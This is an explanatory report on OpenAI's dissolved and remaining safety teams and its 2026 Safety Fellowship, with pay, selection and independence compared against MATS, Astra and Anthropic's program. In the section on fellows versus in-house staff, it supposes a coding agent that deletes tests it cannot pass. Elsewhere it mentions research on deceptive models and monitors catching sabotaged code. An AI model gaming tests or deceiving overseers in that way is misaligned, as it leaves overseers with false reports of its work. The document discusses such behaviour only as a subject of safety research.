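OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already replied to Leike in public. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". In the same statement, reposted by a user as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, they promised further safety research "targeting different timescales". But they mostly emphasized rigorous testing and learning from each model, whereas Superalignment had been set up to prepare for systems that nobody could yet test. Altman separately agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do".

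On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was using (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Their question misstated OpenAI's pledge, which covered only the computing resources it had secured by July 2023.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to NDTV (2024). Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said a year earlier, but the original pledge was for superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI had distinguished from its other safety work. Under Altman's version, testing ChatGPT for harmful answers could count toward the total. In the replies as NDTV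 reported them, neither man said how much computing OpenAI had used so far.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge as worded by using most of the computing power late in that period. But there is strong evidence that the team for which it announced the pledge didn't get the resources it had reason to expect. Half a dozen people described the same shortage, Leike complained of it under his own name, and OpenAI responded by defending a broader commitment without giving figures for the team.

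Departures continued over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He described "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. His count is a critic's estimate, made after he had left, and it depends on which jobs he included.

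### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He had led its policy research and then become senior adviser for AGI readiness. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he advised the executives and the board on whether OpenAI was ready to manage increasingly powerful AI and whether the rest of the world was ready to manage it, including through regulation of companies such as OpenAI.

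His teams also started OpenAI's program for external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. They led the preparation of the company's first several system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that OpenAI publishes with new models. They researched regulation, the economic effects of AI and the control of computing hardware.

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving. He wanted more time and freedom to publish than OpenAI allowed, although he thought some limits on publication were reasonable for a company. He wanted to be less biased and to have others see him that way. He felt he had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what he thought they needed to do.

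Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. News reports often quoted the line as an accusation, but Brundage encouraged people to work at OpenAI, particularly on safety and security.

The team ended with Brundage's departure. Its economists, led by Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI scholar, moved to the group under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members joined various teams. According to NBC DFW, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company fully supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry.

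OpenAI lost a group whose job included telling its leaders where they were falling short. The loss affected alignment research less directly, because the group worked mostly on policy. Brundage thought policy research was better done outside a company more often than safety and security work was. He left because of the limits on publishing and the conflict of interest, which are also reasons a lab might pay for research by people it doesn't employ.

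### Mission Alignment

Altman announced on September 25, 2024, that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. Achiam had joined OpenAI in 2017, worked mainly on AI safety and helped create the *Spinning Up* course. The team's name is misleading to anyone who knows "alignment" as a technical term, because it refers to aligning the company with its mission. On its community site, OpenAI described Achiam's job as helping the organization with "defining and evangelizing the mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity".

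Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team in recent weeks and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Its author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, but other sources support the main facts. Achiam's personal site, *Just Josh*, lists February 2026 as the start of his new job as OpenAI's chief futurist. According to Panda's *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team* (2026), OpenAI called the change a routine reorganization.

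Superalignment ran experiments on how to train and check AI models, while Mission Alignment promoted the company's purpose. Mission Alignment started four months after Superalignment closed and had less than a third as many people. Superalignment's members had gone to other research teams. The descriptions of the two teams therefore don't support The Next Web's claim that Mission Alignment was Superalignment's successor, which suggests that OpenAI shut down the same research twice.

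The link with AGI Readiness was closer. Brundage wrote that he was working with Achiam to transfer some of his team's projects to Mission Alignment. But Altman had announced Mission Alignment a month before AGI Readiness ended, so it can't have begun simply as a replacement. Mission Alignment was itself dissolved 16 months after it was created.

### What remained in early 2026

OpenAI still had safety teams after these closures. In an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed a preparedness team and separate research teams for safety and alignment. The research teams worked on making models safe, reliable and robust.

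The preparedness team, formed in 2023, tested whether new models had dangerous abilities and tried to forecast when future models would develop them. OpenAI rated each model's risk after adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests or limiting who could use it. Under rules updated in 2025, the company could release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. It could continue to develop a model rated "high", but not one rated above that.

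Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, became head of preparedness in February 2026. Altman called him "by far the best candidate". The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quoted Scandinaro warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and saying there was "not much time" to do the work. OpenAI had recently given one of its new coding models a high risk rating for cybersecurity.

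OpenAI dissolved his preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. The team was still in place when OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship in April, so the claim that OpenAI had no safety teams left by then is wrong.

OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee of the board less than two weeks after disbanding Superalignment. Its members were Altman and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Morris pointed out that Altman's role was likely to attract scrutiny after Leike's criticisms. The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety procedures.

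In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman left, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined them. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee, along with the full board, would have the authority to delay a model's release until safety concerns were addressed.

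None of the dissolved teams is known to have had this power to stop a launch. But the committee oversees research and testing that other people do, so it couldn't take over Superalignment's experiments. OpenAI's management briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases, so its judgment depends partly on what managers tell it. The committee also meets OpenAI's safety and security staff and receives reports on models after their release.

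### Paying for alignment research elsewhere

On February 19, 2026, a week after the news about Mission Alignment, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for outside alignment research (Business Today, 2026). The money went to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in 2025. The grant was worth about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund's total of just over £27 million. Other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the fund's first round supported more than 60 projects.

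A typical project receives between £50,000 and £1 million and may also get computing resources and expert help. The subjects extend well beyond machine learning to fields such as game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI stated that its money would only let the fund support more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed, and would not influence how the institute chose projects. This gave OpenAI less control than it had over Fast Grants, which it ran itself.

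The grant was smaller than the $10 million Fast Grants program, although Schmidt may have provided part of that money. It was also much smaller than the 20% pledge, which *The New Yorker* estimated could have been worth more than a billion dollars. The grant and the pledge are hard to compare directly because the grant pays for people and ideas as well as computing.

OpenAI wrote that its current methods might stop working as AI changes, and that independent researchers could develop theories that don't fit any one company's plans. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told Computer Weekly that the grant complemented the company's internal work. OpenAI also wrote that some alignment research needs frontier models and a great deal of computing, and that independent researchers often find such work difficult. By that account, outside grants can add to a lab's own alignment research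 but can't replace all of it. An outsider would have struggled to run Superalignment's experiments on GPT-4, for example.

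## The call for applications in April 2026 and its terms

OpenAI posted the call for applications on its main site and its alignment blog on April 6, 2026, less than seven weeks after its grant to the Alignment Project. Through the fellowship, it offered to pay individual outsiders directly. The post covered dates, subjects and expected results, but OpenAI sent readers to the application form for pay, benefits and eligibility.

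Most of the public detail about the form comes from Scholars World, a Nigerian scholarship site that reposted it. The site isn't a careful source, since its own summary puts the program in San Francisco when the workspace is in Berkeley. But outside evidence supports some of the passages it seems to have copied. Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces Safety Fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness* (2026), published the day after the launch, quotes OpenAI telling applicants that they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. The same sentence appears in the repost but not in the announcement, so both sites probably took it from the form.

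### Who could apply

In the announcement, OpenAI invited people from many fields and put research ability, technical judgment and execution ahead of credentials. In the application form, it more narrowly sought people who code well in Python, can make progress on vague problems and are "excited to transition into full-time empirical AI safety research". Applicants also needed some research experience, but not publications. A social scientist who studies why people trust chatbots would fit the announcement, but might fail the technical assessments if they couldn't program.

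The form doesn't exclude established safety researchers, but "transition into" suggests that OpenAI mainly had newcomers in mind. Fellows work 40 hours a week, so a professor would probably need leave from teaching.

OpenAI offered help with two US visas, the J-1 for exchange visitors and the F-1 for students. F-1 holders can do work related to their degree, during the course or, more often, after graduation, but they need approval from the university official who handles foreign students' records. OpenAI wrote that it might be able to help in other situations and asked applicants to describe theirs. Anthropic told applicants to its own fellowship that it couldn't currently sponsor visas.

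Fellows may work remotely, but OpenAI stated in the form that it preferred Berkeley because fellows there could meet their mentors, who are based in San Francisco. It's unclear whether a remote fellow may live outside the United States. Scholars World lists "All Countries" as eligible, but in its own summary rather than in the passages that match the form.

### Subjects, results and mentors

OpenAI named seven priority areas:

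- safety evaluation
- ethics
- robustness, or reliable behavior on unusual and hostile inputs
- scalable mitigations, or safeguards that still work as models and their use grow
- safety methods that protect users' privacy
- agentic oversight
- high-severity misuse

The list ended with "among others", so a project on another subject could still qualify. It left out interpretability and weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI had suggested as topics for its Fast Grants in 2023. The closest item to scalable oversight, another Fast Grants topic, was agentic oversight.

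OpenAI was "especially interested" in work that was empirically grounded, technically strong and relevant to other researchers. This favors experiments over theory. The pixel game in the 2018 debate paper, for example, would fit the call better than that paper's complexity theory argument. A theorist might do better with the Alignment Project, which funds work in subjects such as game theory.

Dawan Africa quotes the research each fellow should finish as "a paper submission, benchmark, or dataset", which differs slightly from the announcement's wording. Under that wording, a fellow who writes a paper has to submit it but doesn't need a journal or conference to accept it. That is reasonable for a program of this length, because peer review often takes months. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement what counts as substantial, or what happens if a fellow doesn't finish.

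The form listed 16 potential mentors from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, including Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Micah Carroll, Chloé Bakalar and Karan Singhal. OpenAI promised "ongoing mentorship" but no minimum amount, whereas it promised its 2018 Scholars at least an hour a week. The public terms don't cover what happens to a fellow whose mentor leaves. Safety staff can leave suddenly. In October 2026, a few weeks into the term, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

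### Pay and computing

According to Scholars World, the stipend is $3,850 a week. This is plausible, since Anthropic gives the same weekly figure for its own fellows and Constellation helps to run both programs. The term starts on a Monday and ends on a Friday, and it covers 21 working weeks. If OpenAI pays for all of them, including the holidays, a fellow receives

21 weeks × $3,850 = $80,850

before tax. This works out at about $96 an hour, or $16,700 a month, roughly twice the Astra stipend. Over a full year it would come to about $200,000, not far below the $220,000 salary that OpenAI advertised for its Residency in 2026.

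OpenAI also provides computing "as needed", up to about $15,000 a month. The term lasts about 4.8 months, so the most a fellow could use is about

4.8 months × $15,000 = $72,000

The two figures total about $153,000, but not all of this is pay. The computing money is a maximum, and a fellow whose project needs little computing may receive much less. The public terms don't specify who decides how much a project needs.

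For a fellow without support from a university or company, the computing could matter as much as the stipend. If a high-end AI chip rents for $3 an hour, $15,000 a month pays for nearly seven of them running day and night. That is enough to retrain small open-weight models many times, but far too little to train a frontier model. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives outside researchers up to $1,000 in API credits to use over 12 months, a fifteenth of what a fellow could use in one month.

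The form is a little clearer than the announcement about whether the computing money covers models other than OpenAI's. According to the form, applicants should expect to work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, and the APIs aren't limited to OpenAI's. A fellow might be able to test the same safeguard on models from several companies. But the form doesn't specify how much of the $15,000 would come as OpenAI credits.

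The program lasts 145 days, just under five months, but some reports got the length wrong. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, wrote that it would run for six months, probably because the dates fall in six different calendar months. A six-month term would put the total stipend at about $100,000, five weeks' pay too much. A total of more than $111,000 has also circulated, but a fellow would need almost 29 weeks to earn that.

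### Selection

Applications were open for four weeks, until May 3. Selection had three stages:

1. OpenAI reviewed the application and references.
2. Applicants took technical assessments and had interviews.
3. Applicants had a live interview with one or more potential mentors.

The last stage probably gave mentors some say in who was chosen, and it meant an applicant's chances could depend on whether a suitable mentor was available. Someone with a strong proposal on privacy, for instance, would need one of the 16 mentors to want to supervise it.

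OpenAI asked applicants for the contact details of people who could act as references, although Dawan Africa reported that it required a letter. Decisions about applicants with no PhD or publications probably depended heavily on the references and the technical assessments.

OpenAI said it would review every application and notify successful applicants by July 25, almost 12 weeks after the deadline, but gave no date for telling the others. It had promised an answer within four weeks for the 2023 Fast Grants, but those were for project funding, and selection for the fellowship included tests and interviews. A fellow who heard on the last day had seven weeks to leave a job, move to Berkeley and, if necessary, get a visa.

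There is little evidence about how hard it was to get into the fellowship. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places it in the most competitive group, along with Astra, the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, a mentoring program for new safety researchers. The author filled in the ranking with Claude's help and called it "somewhat vibes based", so the ranking mostly reflects the fellowship's reputation.

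*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who had finished a degree at the University of Virginia in three years and written three research papers, none of them on AI safety. Astra and the OpenAI fellowship both rejected the applicant, but MATS, a comparable program, then made an offer. Eight of the nine MATS research streams the applicant tried had also said no, and the applicant put some of this down to luck. One case isn't enough to tell what OpenAI was looking for.

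### What the public terms leave out

OpenAI didn't announce how many fellows it would take, so outsiders can't work out the acceptance rate or what OpenAI is spending. The list of 16 mentors is only a rough guide to the number, because some may have taken several fellows and others none. At the reported rates, ten fellows would cost up to about $1.5 million in stipends and computing, and 30 would cost up to about $4.6 million. Both totals are less than the $7.5 million that OpenAI gave the Alignment Project in February.

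The announcement also doesn't cover who owns the fellows' work, whether OpenAI reviews papers before publication, or what fellows must keep confidential, and neither do the parts of the form that Scholars World reposted. OpenAI may well have set these rules in an agreement that fellows signed on joining, but applicants and readers of the research can't learn them from the public terms.

Ownership matters most for benchmarks and datasets. If a fellow writes 2,000 questions to test whether models help with cyberattacks, whoever owns them decides whether other labs can use them. The owner may also want to keep some questions private, because a model trained on them will score too well. OpenAI required its 2018 Scholars to publish the code of their final projects. It set no such requirement in the 2026 announcement, although it asked for work relevant to the wider research community and presumably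 wants most of it published.

A review before publication could be harmless or could undermine the research, depending on its limits. If a fellow found a way to make a current OpenAI model give instructions for a dangerous attack, OpenAI would reasonably want time to fix the problem before the method became public. But if it could delay a paper for as long as it liked, it could also hold back a result that was merely embarrassing. A fixed maximum delay would give OpenAI time to fix the problem without letting it suppress embarrassing results.

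Fellows can't use OpenAI's internal systems, but they work closely with people who can, so they may learn things that OpenAI hasn't released. A mentor might, for example, mention an unpublished result to explain why an experiment is pointless. Without a clear rule on what is confidential, a cautious fellow might withhold things from a paper even though they were free to publish them.

OpenAI has been more open about the rules for another group of outsiders. In November 2026 it began letting four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its safety work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on publication, disclosure periods, conflicts of interest and dispute resolution. Embedded assessors see confidential systems and judge OpenAI's own work, so they need more detailed rules than fellows do. Still, OpenAI could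 publish a shorter set of rules for the fellowship without revealing anything sensitive.

The terms also don't commit OpenAI to acting on what the fellows find. Waters noted that the company hadn't explained how it would use their findings in decisions about its products. A fellow might show that a safeguard fails on long tasks, publish the result and never learn whether OpenAI changed anything.

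## Criticism of the launch and the replies to it

OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media at 12:12 p.m. on April 6, 2026, according to The Next Web. Hours earlier, The New Yorker had published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an 18,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow pointed out the timing on social media, and much of the early discussion of the fellowship focused on the article.

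### The New Yorker investigation

Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarized their finding that people close to Altman had privately questioned whether he could be trusted to run OpenAI.

The main documents came from two former colleagues. Before the board fired Altman in 2023, Ilya Sutskever compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages and other material to show that Altman shouldn't be in charge. One of his memos opens with a list of Altman's habits, starting with "Lying", according to Tech Brew. Dario Amodei kept more than 200 pages of notes while at OpenAI.

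Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither collection contained a smoking gun, only many smaller alleged deceptions. One concerns Microsoft's 2019 investment. Amodei wanted to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter that required it to stop competing with, and start helping, any rival close to building safe AGI. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could block OpenAI from merging with such a rival. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this. The contract would show whether Microsoft had the veto, but only the people present know what Altman said about it.

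The evidence for the claims about safety research is more mixed. The closures of Superalignment and AGI Readiness were already public, and Jan Leike said on the record that the promise of a Superalignment team was "a pretty effective retention tool". The low figure for Superalignment's computing power came from unnamed people, and an unnamed researcher added that most of it was on OpenAI's oldest machines. Team members believed that OpenAI was saving the better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Some of these people may also have talked to Fortune in 2024, so the two reports don't necessarily confirm each other.

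The claim that OpenAI changed its tax filings is the easiest to check. US nonprofits file a yearly return called Form 990, which includes a mission statement. OpenAI's statement used to describe AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the newer version, the mission is only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the change in the form for 2024, released in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reported it six weeks before The New Yorker did. Farrow and Marantz also found that OpenAI no longer mentioned safety among its most significant activities.

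The filing is good evidence of how OpenAI chose to describe itself, but weak evidence of what its researchers were doing. The shorter wording wasn't new, since OpenAI had used almost the same phrase in September 2024 to describe Joshua Achiam's job on the Mission Alignment team.

One remark from the article spread widely. When the journalists asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar disaster, an OpenAI representative asked what they meant and said, "That's not, like, a thing." The remark came from a press officer, so it is weak evidence about the research. Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about OpenAI, had some sympathy because "existential safety" isn't a standard term, but he thought the representative should have understood it.

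The other remark was Altman's: "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff." The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* presented this as his explanation of why so many safety researchers had left. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Altman also insists that safety is still a priority and promises "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Altman's attitude may well have put people off, but the researchers who publicly explained their departures gave more specific reasons. Leike complained about priorities and computing power, and Miles Brundage wanted more freedom to publish.

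### OpenAI's response

The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not publicly answered the article's specific claims. OpenAI had disputed some of them to the journalists before publication, including the claim about the chips. Altman told the journalists that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, but that AI changes too quickly for that.

The most detailed defense of OpenAI's safety work came from an employee who posts under the name roon. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, roon described the alignment team as "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI" and wrote that teams usually dissolve because of the people in them, not because the work has stopped. When someone asked whether the team worked on existential safety under another name, roon replied that it did so as much as Superalignment ever had, and gave as examples looking for deceptive behavior,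 getting models to confess to misbehavior, and supervising their chain of thought.

As a member of the alignment team, roon had direct knowledge of it but also an obvious reason to defend it, and roon's comments included no figures. They were about 2026, so they could be true even if OpenAI had given Superalignment far too little computing power two years earlier.

Altman responded in a blog post on April 10, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called the article "incendiary", as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reported.

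### The timing of the launch

The suspicion that OpenAI launched the fellowship to answer the article is plausible. The company knew the article was coming, because Farrow and Marantz had interviewed Altman and asked for comment. It also published a policy paper on superintelligence that day. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argued in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that Altman often tries to "change the narrative with hype" when he is in trouble. Marcus was writing about the policy paper, but the same suspicion could apply to the fellowship.

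However, OpenAI can't have assembled the program that morning. The announcement linked to a working application form and gave an address at Constellation set up for the fellowship. The form, as Scholars World reposted it, already listed the mentors and the stipend. Someone had to recruit those mentors, approve a budget and arrange desks with Constellation beforehand.

Preparing the fellowship need not have taken long, because Constellation already had most of what was needed. Its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* has the same September-to-February period, the same computing limit of $15,000 a month and nearly the same wording on visas. Constellation also manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship. OpenAI could copy from these programs, so it might have needed weeks rather than months and could have started after it learned about the article.

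OpenAI may have chosen the date simply to fit the same calendar as Astra, whose strategy and governance stream also closed applications on May 3. If OpenAI wanted that deadline and about four weeks for applications, it would have opened them on or around Monday, April 6.

OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have invented the fellowship in reaction to the published article. It is unknown whether OpenAI chose the day or hour of the announcement with the article in mind. A company can easily bring forward or delay an announcement that is ready, and its preparations would look the same from outside. Dated drafts or messages between OpenAI and Constellation about the launch could settle the question.

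### Whether fellows replace in-house researchers

The Next Web also raised a more serious objection, that OpenAI was sending safety questions to outsiders "at arm's length" instead of rebuilding its own safety teams. The fellowship depends on OpenAI's own safety researchers as mentors, which weakens the objection. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* gives the specialties of several people who are also on the fellowship's list. For example, Gabriel Wu is an alignment researcher, and Dylan Sam works on safer training data and on monitoring models for harmful behavior.

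Employees and fellows can also do different things about the same problem. Suppose an OpenAI coding agent has started deleting tests it can't pass. An employee may be able to search the training records for when this began, change the reward and retrain the model. The employee can also argue for delaying the release. A fellow can't do any of this, but can measure how often the released model deletes tests, run the same experiment on Anthropic's and Google's models, and spend months on the comparison even if no product team needs it. The resulting test would be useful to other labs too, provided that OpenAI lets the fellow publish it.

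The fellowship is also far too small to be a replacement. Even with 30 fellows, it would cost less than 1% of what The New Yorker thought the 20% computing pledge could be worth, though the pledge covered four years. Fellows could not take over from AGI Readiness either, because the public terms give them no role in advising OpenAI's leaders.

Mowshowitz made a different criticism of OpenAI's research, which the fellowship does little to answer. He accepted that the company does useful alignment work, but thought that most of it improves current and near-future systems in the hope that the methods will carry over to much more capable ones. He saw no viable plan for superintelligence. The fellowship also leans toward current systems, because OpenAI asked for empirical work and fellows can only experiment on models that are already available. Anyone who shares his view would want OpenAI to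 change its own research agenda, not just add a few outside papers on today's models.

In response to the policy paper, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, wrote that a fellowship "does not quite discharge your duties to the civilization you're gambling with". He meant a fellowship for research on the paper's proposals, such as public wealth funds, not the Safety Fellowship. His complaint that the response is tiny compared with the danger would apply to the Safety Fellowship as well.

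There is no evidence that OpenAI cut in-house safety jobs to pay for fellows. The remaining worry is that a cheap outside program may make a company look more committed to safety than its internal decisions justify. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many people and how much computing power OpenAI assigns to safety, and roon's description included neither number.

### Pay, mentors and independence

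OpenAI described the fellows' work as "independent safety and alignment research", but it selects and pays the fellows and supplies their mentors. In the same post, while discussing the Anthropic Institute and OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show, Mowshowitz made the general objection that people funded by a lab "can't be fully objective even if everyone is trying hard". He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for the same reason.

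This can matter even when a fellow is honest. The application form sought people who want to move into full-time safety research, and OpenAI is one of the main employers in that field. A fellow who hopes for a job or a good reference from OpenAI has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. The mentor may be a friend by January, and may have worked on the safeguard the fellow is testing.

The objection is weaker for research that others can replicate. If a fellow reports that a monitoring system catches 90% of sabotaged code, and publishes the code and data, another group can repeat the experiment without trusting anyone at OpenAI. The fellows' lack of internal access helps here, because results obtained with open-weight models or public APIs don't depend on OpenAI's confidential records. Replication helps much less when the conclusion depends on judgment, such as whether a 10% failure rate is acceptable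 in a product.

It does not help with research that never happens. For example, an applicant might want to find out whether OpenAI leaves unfavorable test results out of its system cards. An OpenAI mentor would probably have to agree to supervise the project, and might decline for good reasons, such as its need for records that fellows can't see. Readers of the fellows' papers would then never learn about the proposal, and could easily mistake a list of convenient topics for a full account of the problems.

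If fellows who work in Berkeley have a disagreement, they can discuss it with researchers whom OpenAI doesn't pay. But Constellation isn't neutral, because it helps run the labs' fellowships and so has reasons to stay on good terms with them.

A fellow can still produce a sound benchmark or a convincing experiment, but the pay and mentoring make some of the program's findings less reliable as evidence. A fellow's judgment that OpenAI behaves responsibly should carry little weight. An unfavorable judgment should carry rather more, because the fellow would have had something to lose by publishing it.

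### The case for the program

OpenAI said the fellowship would support outside research and "develop the next generation of talent". The second aim doesn't depend on anyone trusting OpenAI, because a person who learns to run safety experiments in Berkeley can take that skill to a university, a government institute or a rival lab.

The main attraction for applicants is probably the paid time. Few people can afford to leave a job for five months to try a new field, and even fewer can also pay for the computing. According to the form, successful fellows in similar programs had come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. The effective altruism movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. *Safety Fellowship*, a listing on a jobs board of the movement, recommended the program for its direct impact and for building skills and contacts.

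Mentoring is another attraction. Yong Zheng-Xin, a spring 2026 Astra fellow, valued the "direct access to experienced researchers" at Constellation. Constellation chose this testimonial for its own recruiting page, and it describes a different program, but OpenAI's fellows who work in the same building can expect something similar.

How much the fellowship adds depends on what its fellows would have done otherwise. If they would all have gone to Astra or MATS, OpenAI has mostly moved people between programs, but extra places are worth much more if those programs are turning away capable people. Astra and OpenAI both rejected the applicant whom MATS accepted, which is slight evidence that places are scarce. Good mentors may be scarcer. Wu, Sam and Kaiwen Wang are on both the OpenAI fellowship's list and MATS's, so the time they spend with fellows in one program is unavailable to the other.

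## How the terms compare with other fellowships for safety researchers

Similar programs already existed when OpenAI announced its fellowship in April 2026. MATS, a nonprofit, has paired newcomers with experienced safety researchers since about 2022, and Anthropic started its own fellowship 16 months before OpenAI did. The work is similar enough that one person could sensibly apply to all three, but the programs differ a good deal in pay, length and who can legally take part.

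### MATS

MATS finds mentors at AI labs, nonprofits and government institutes. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, MATS counted 631 alumni, which makes it much larger than any of the labs' fellowships.

Applicants to MATS first choose broad subjects, such as policy or experimental research, then apply to streams, each with its own mentors and research agenda. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

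Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who keeps track of the project and helps when it gets stuck. Fellows normally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. A fellow with a strong project and the mentor's support can apply to stay for another six to 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply succeed.

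MATS has quickly become more generous. It offered its summer 2026 fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week, and $12,000 for computing. For autumn, it kept the stipend at about the same level and raised the computing budget to $8,000 a month. The winter 2027 fellows will get $1,600 a week and, on the technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing. MATS seems to count four weeks as a month, so a technical fellow's maximum computing budget has risen from $1,000 a week to about $4,000 in three cohorts. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory updated in November, still lists older figures of $1,250 a week and $2,000 for computing.

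### Astra

Constellation opened applications for the first Astra Fellowship in late 2023, together with a program for visiting researchers. It covered housing and travel in both programs and also paid the Astra fellows a stipend. It didn't open applications for a second Astra cohort until August 28, 2025. The University of Southern California's engineering school reposted the call a few days later as *[PhD] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025). The second cohort started in January 2026.

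The next cohort has the same start date, end date and application deadline as OpenAI's fellowship, according to Granted AI, a grants database that copied the call for applications.

Astra has one stream for experiments and another for strategy and governance. Fellows in the experimental stream meet weekly with both a mentor and a research manager, as at MATS. Constellation also helps fellows find jobs afterward, and helps those who want to start an organization with hiring, fundraising and accounting.

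### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic launched its program in December 2024, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Like OpenAI in 2026, Anthropic called its first cohort a pilot, but it also announced the size, 10 to 15 fellows. The company had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year and wanted more people to be able to do such work. The program was mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety.

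Anthropic's first fellows were to work for six months from March 2025, with weekly research meetings. They weren't employees and didn't work from the company's offices, although it promised them regular visits. Anthropic wanted each fellow to finish a paper as first or joint first author.

Anthropic says the program has since grown to more than 200 past and present fellows. It now lasts four months and takes several cohorts a year. The output requirement is also looser, as fellows aim for a "public output", such as a paper, and need not be first author.

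Anthropic has also extended the program beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for January 2027: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Making training run faster, for example, isn't necessarily safety research, so the total of 200 fellows may overstate how many people the program has brought into safety.

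### The terms side by side

The table compares the terms of OpenAI's fellowship with the latest terms of the three older programs. The totals are before tax. The computing totals are what a fellow could use over the whole program, not money every fellow will receive.

| | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program | Astra, experimental stream | MATS, winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 21 weeks | 4 months, with a possible extension | 21 weeks | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months |
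| Stipend | $3,850 a week, about $81,000 in total | $3,850 a week in the US, about $67,000 in total | $8,400 a month, about $40,000 in total | $1,600 a week, $19,200 in total, plus housing, travel and weekday meals |
| Compute | Up to about $15,000 a month, $72,000 in total | About $15,000 a month, $60,000 in total | Up to $15,000 a month, $72,000 in total | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, $48,000 in total |
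| Place | Berkeley preferred, remote possible | Berkeley, London, or remote in the US, UK or Canada | Berkeley, or London for people based in the UK; rarely remote | Berkeley or London; remote in some cases |
| Work permit | Help with J-1 and F-1 visas | Fellow must have or obtain a US, UK or Canadian permit without Anthropic's help | Help with J-1 and F-1 visas | J-1 visa for Berkeley, no visa help for London |
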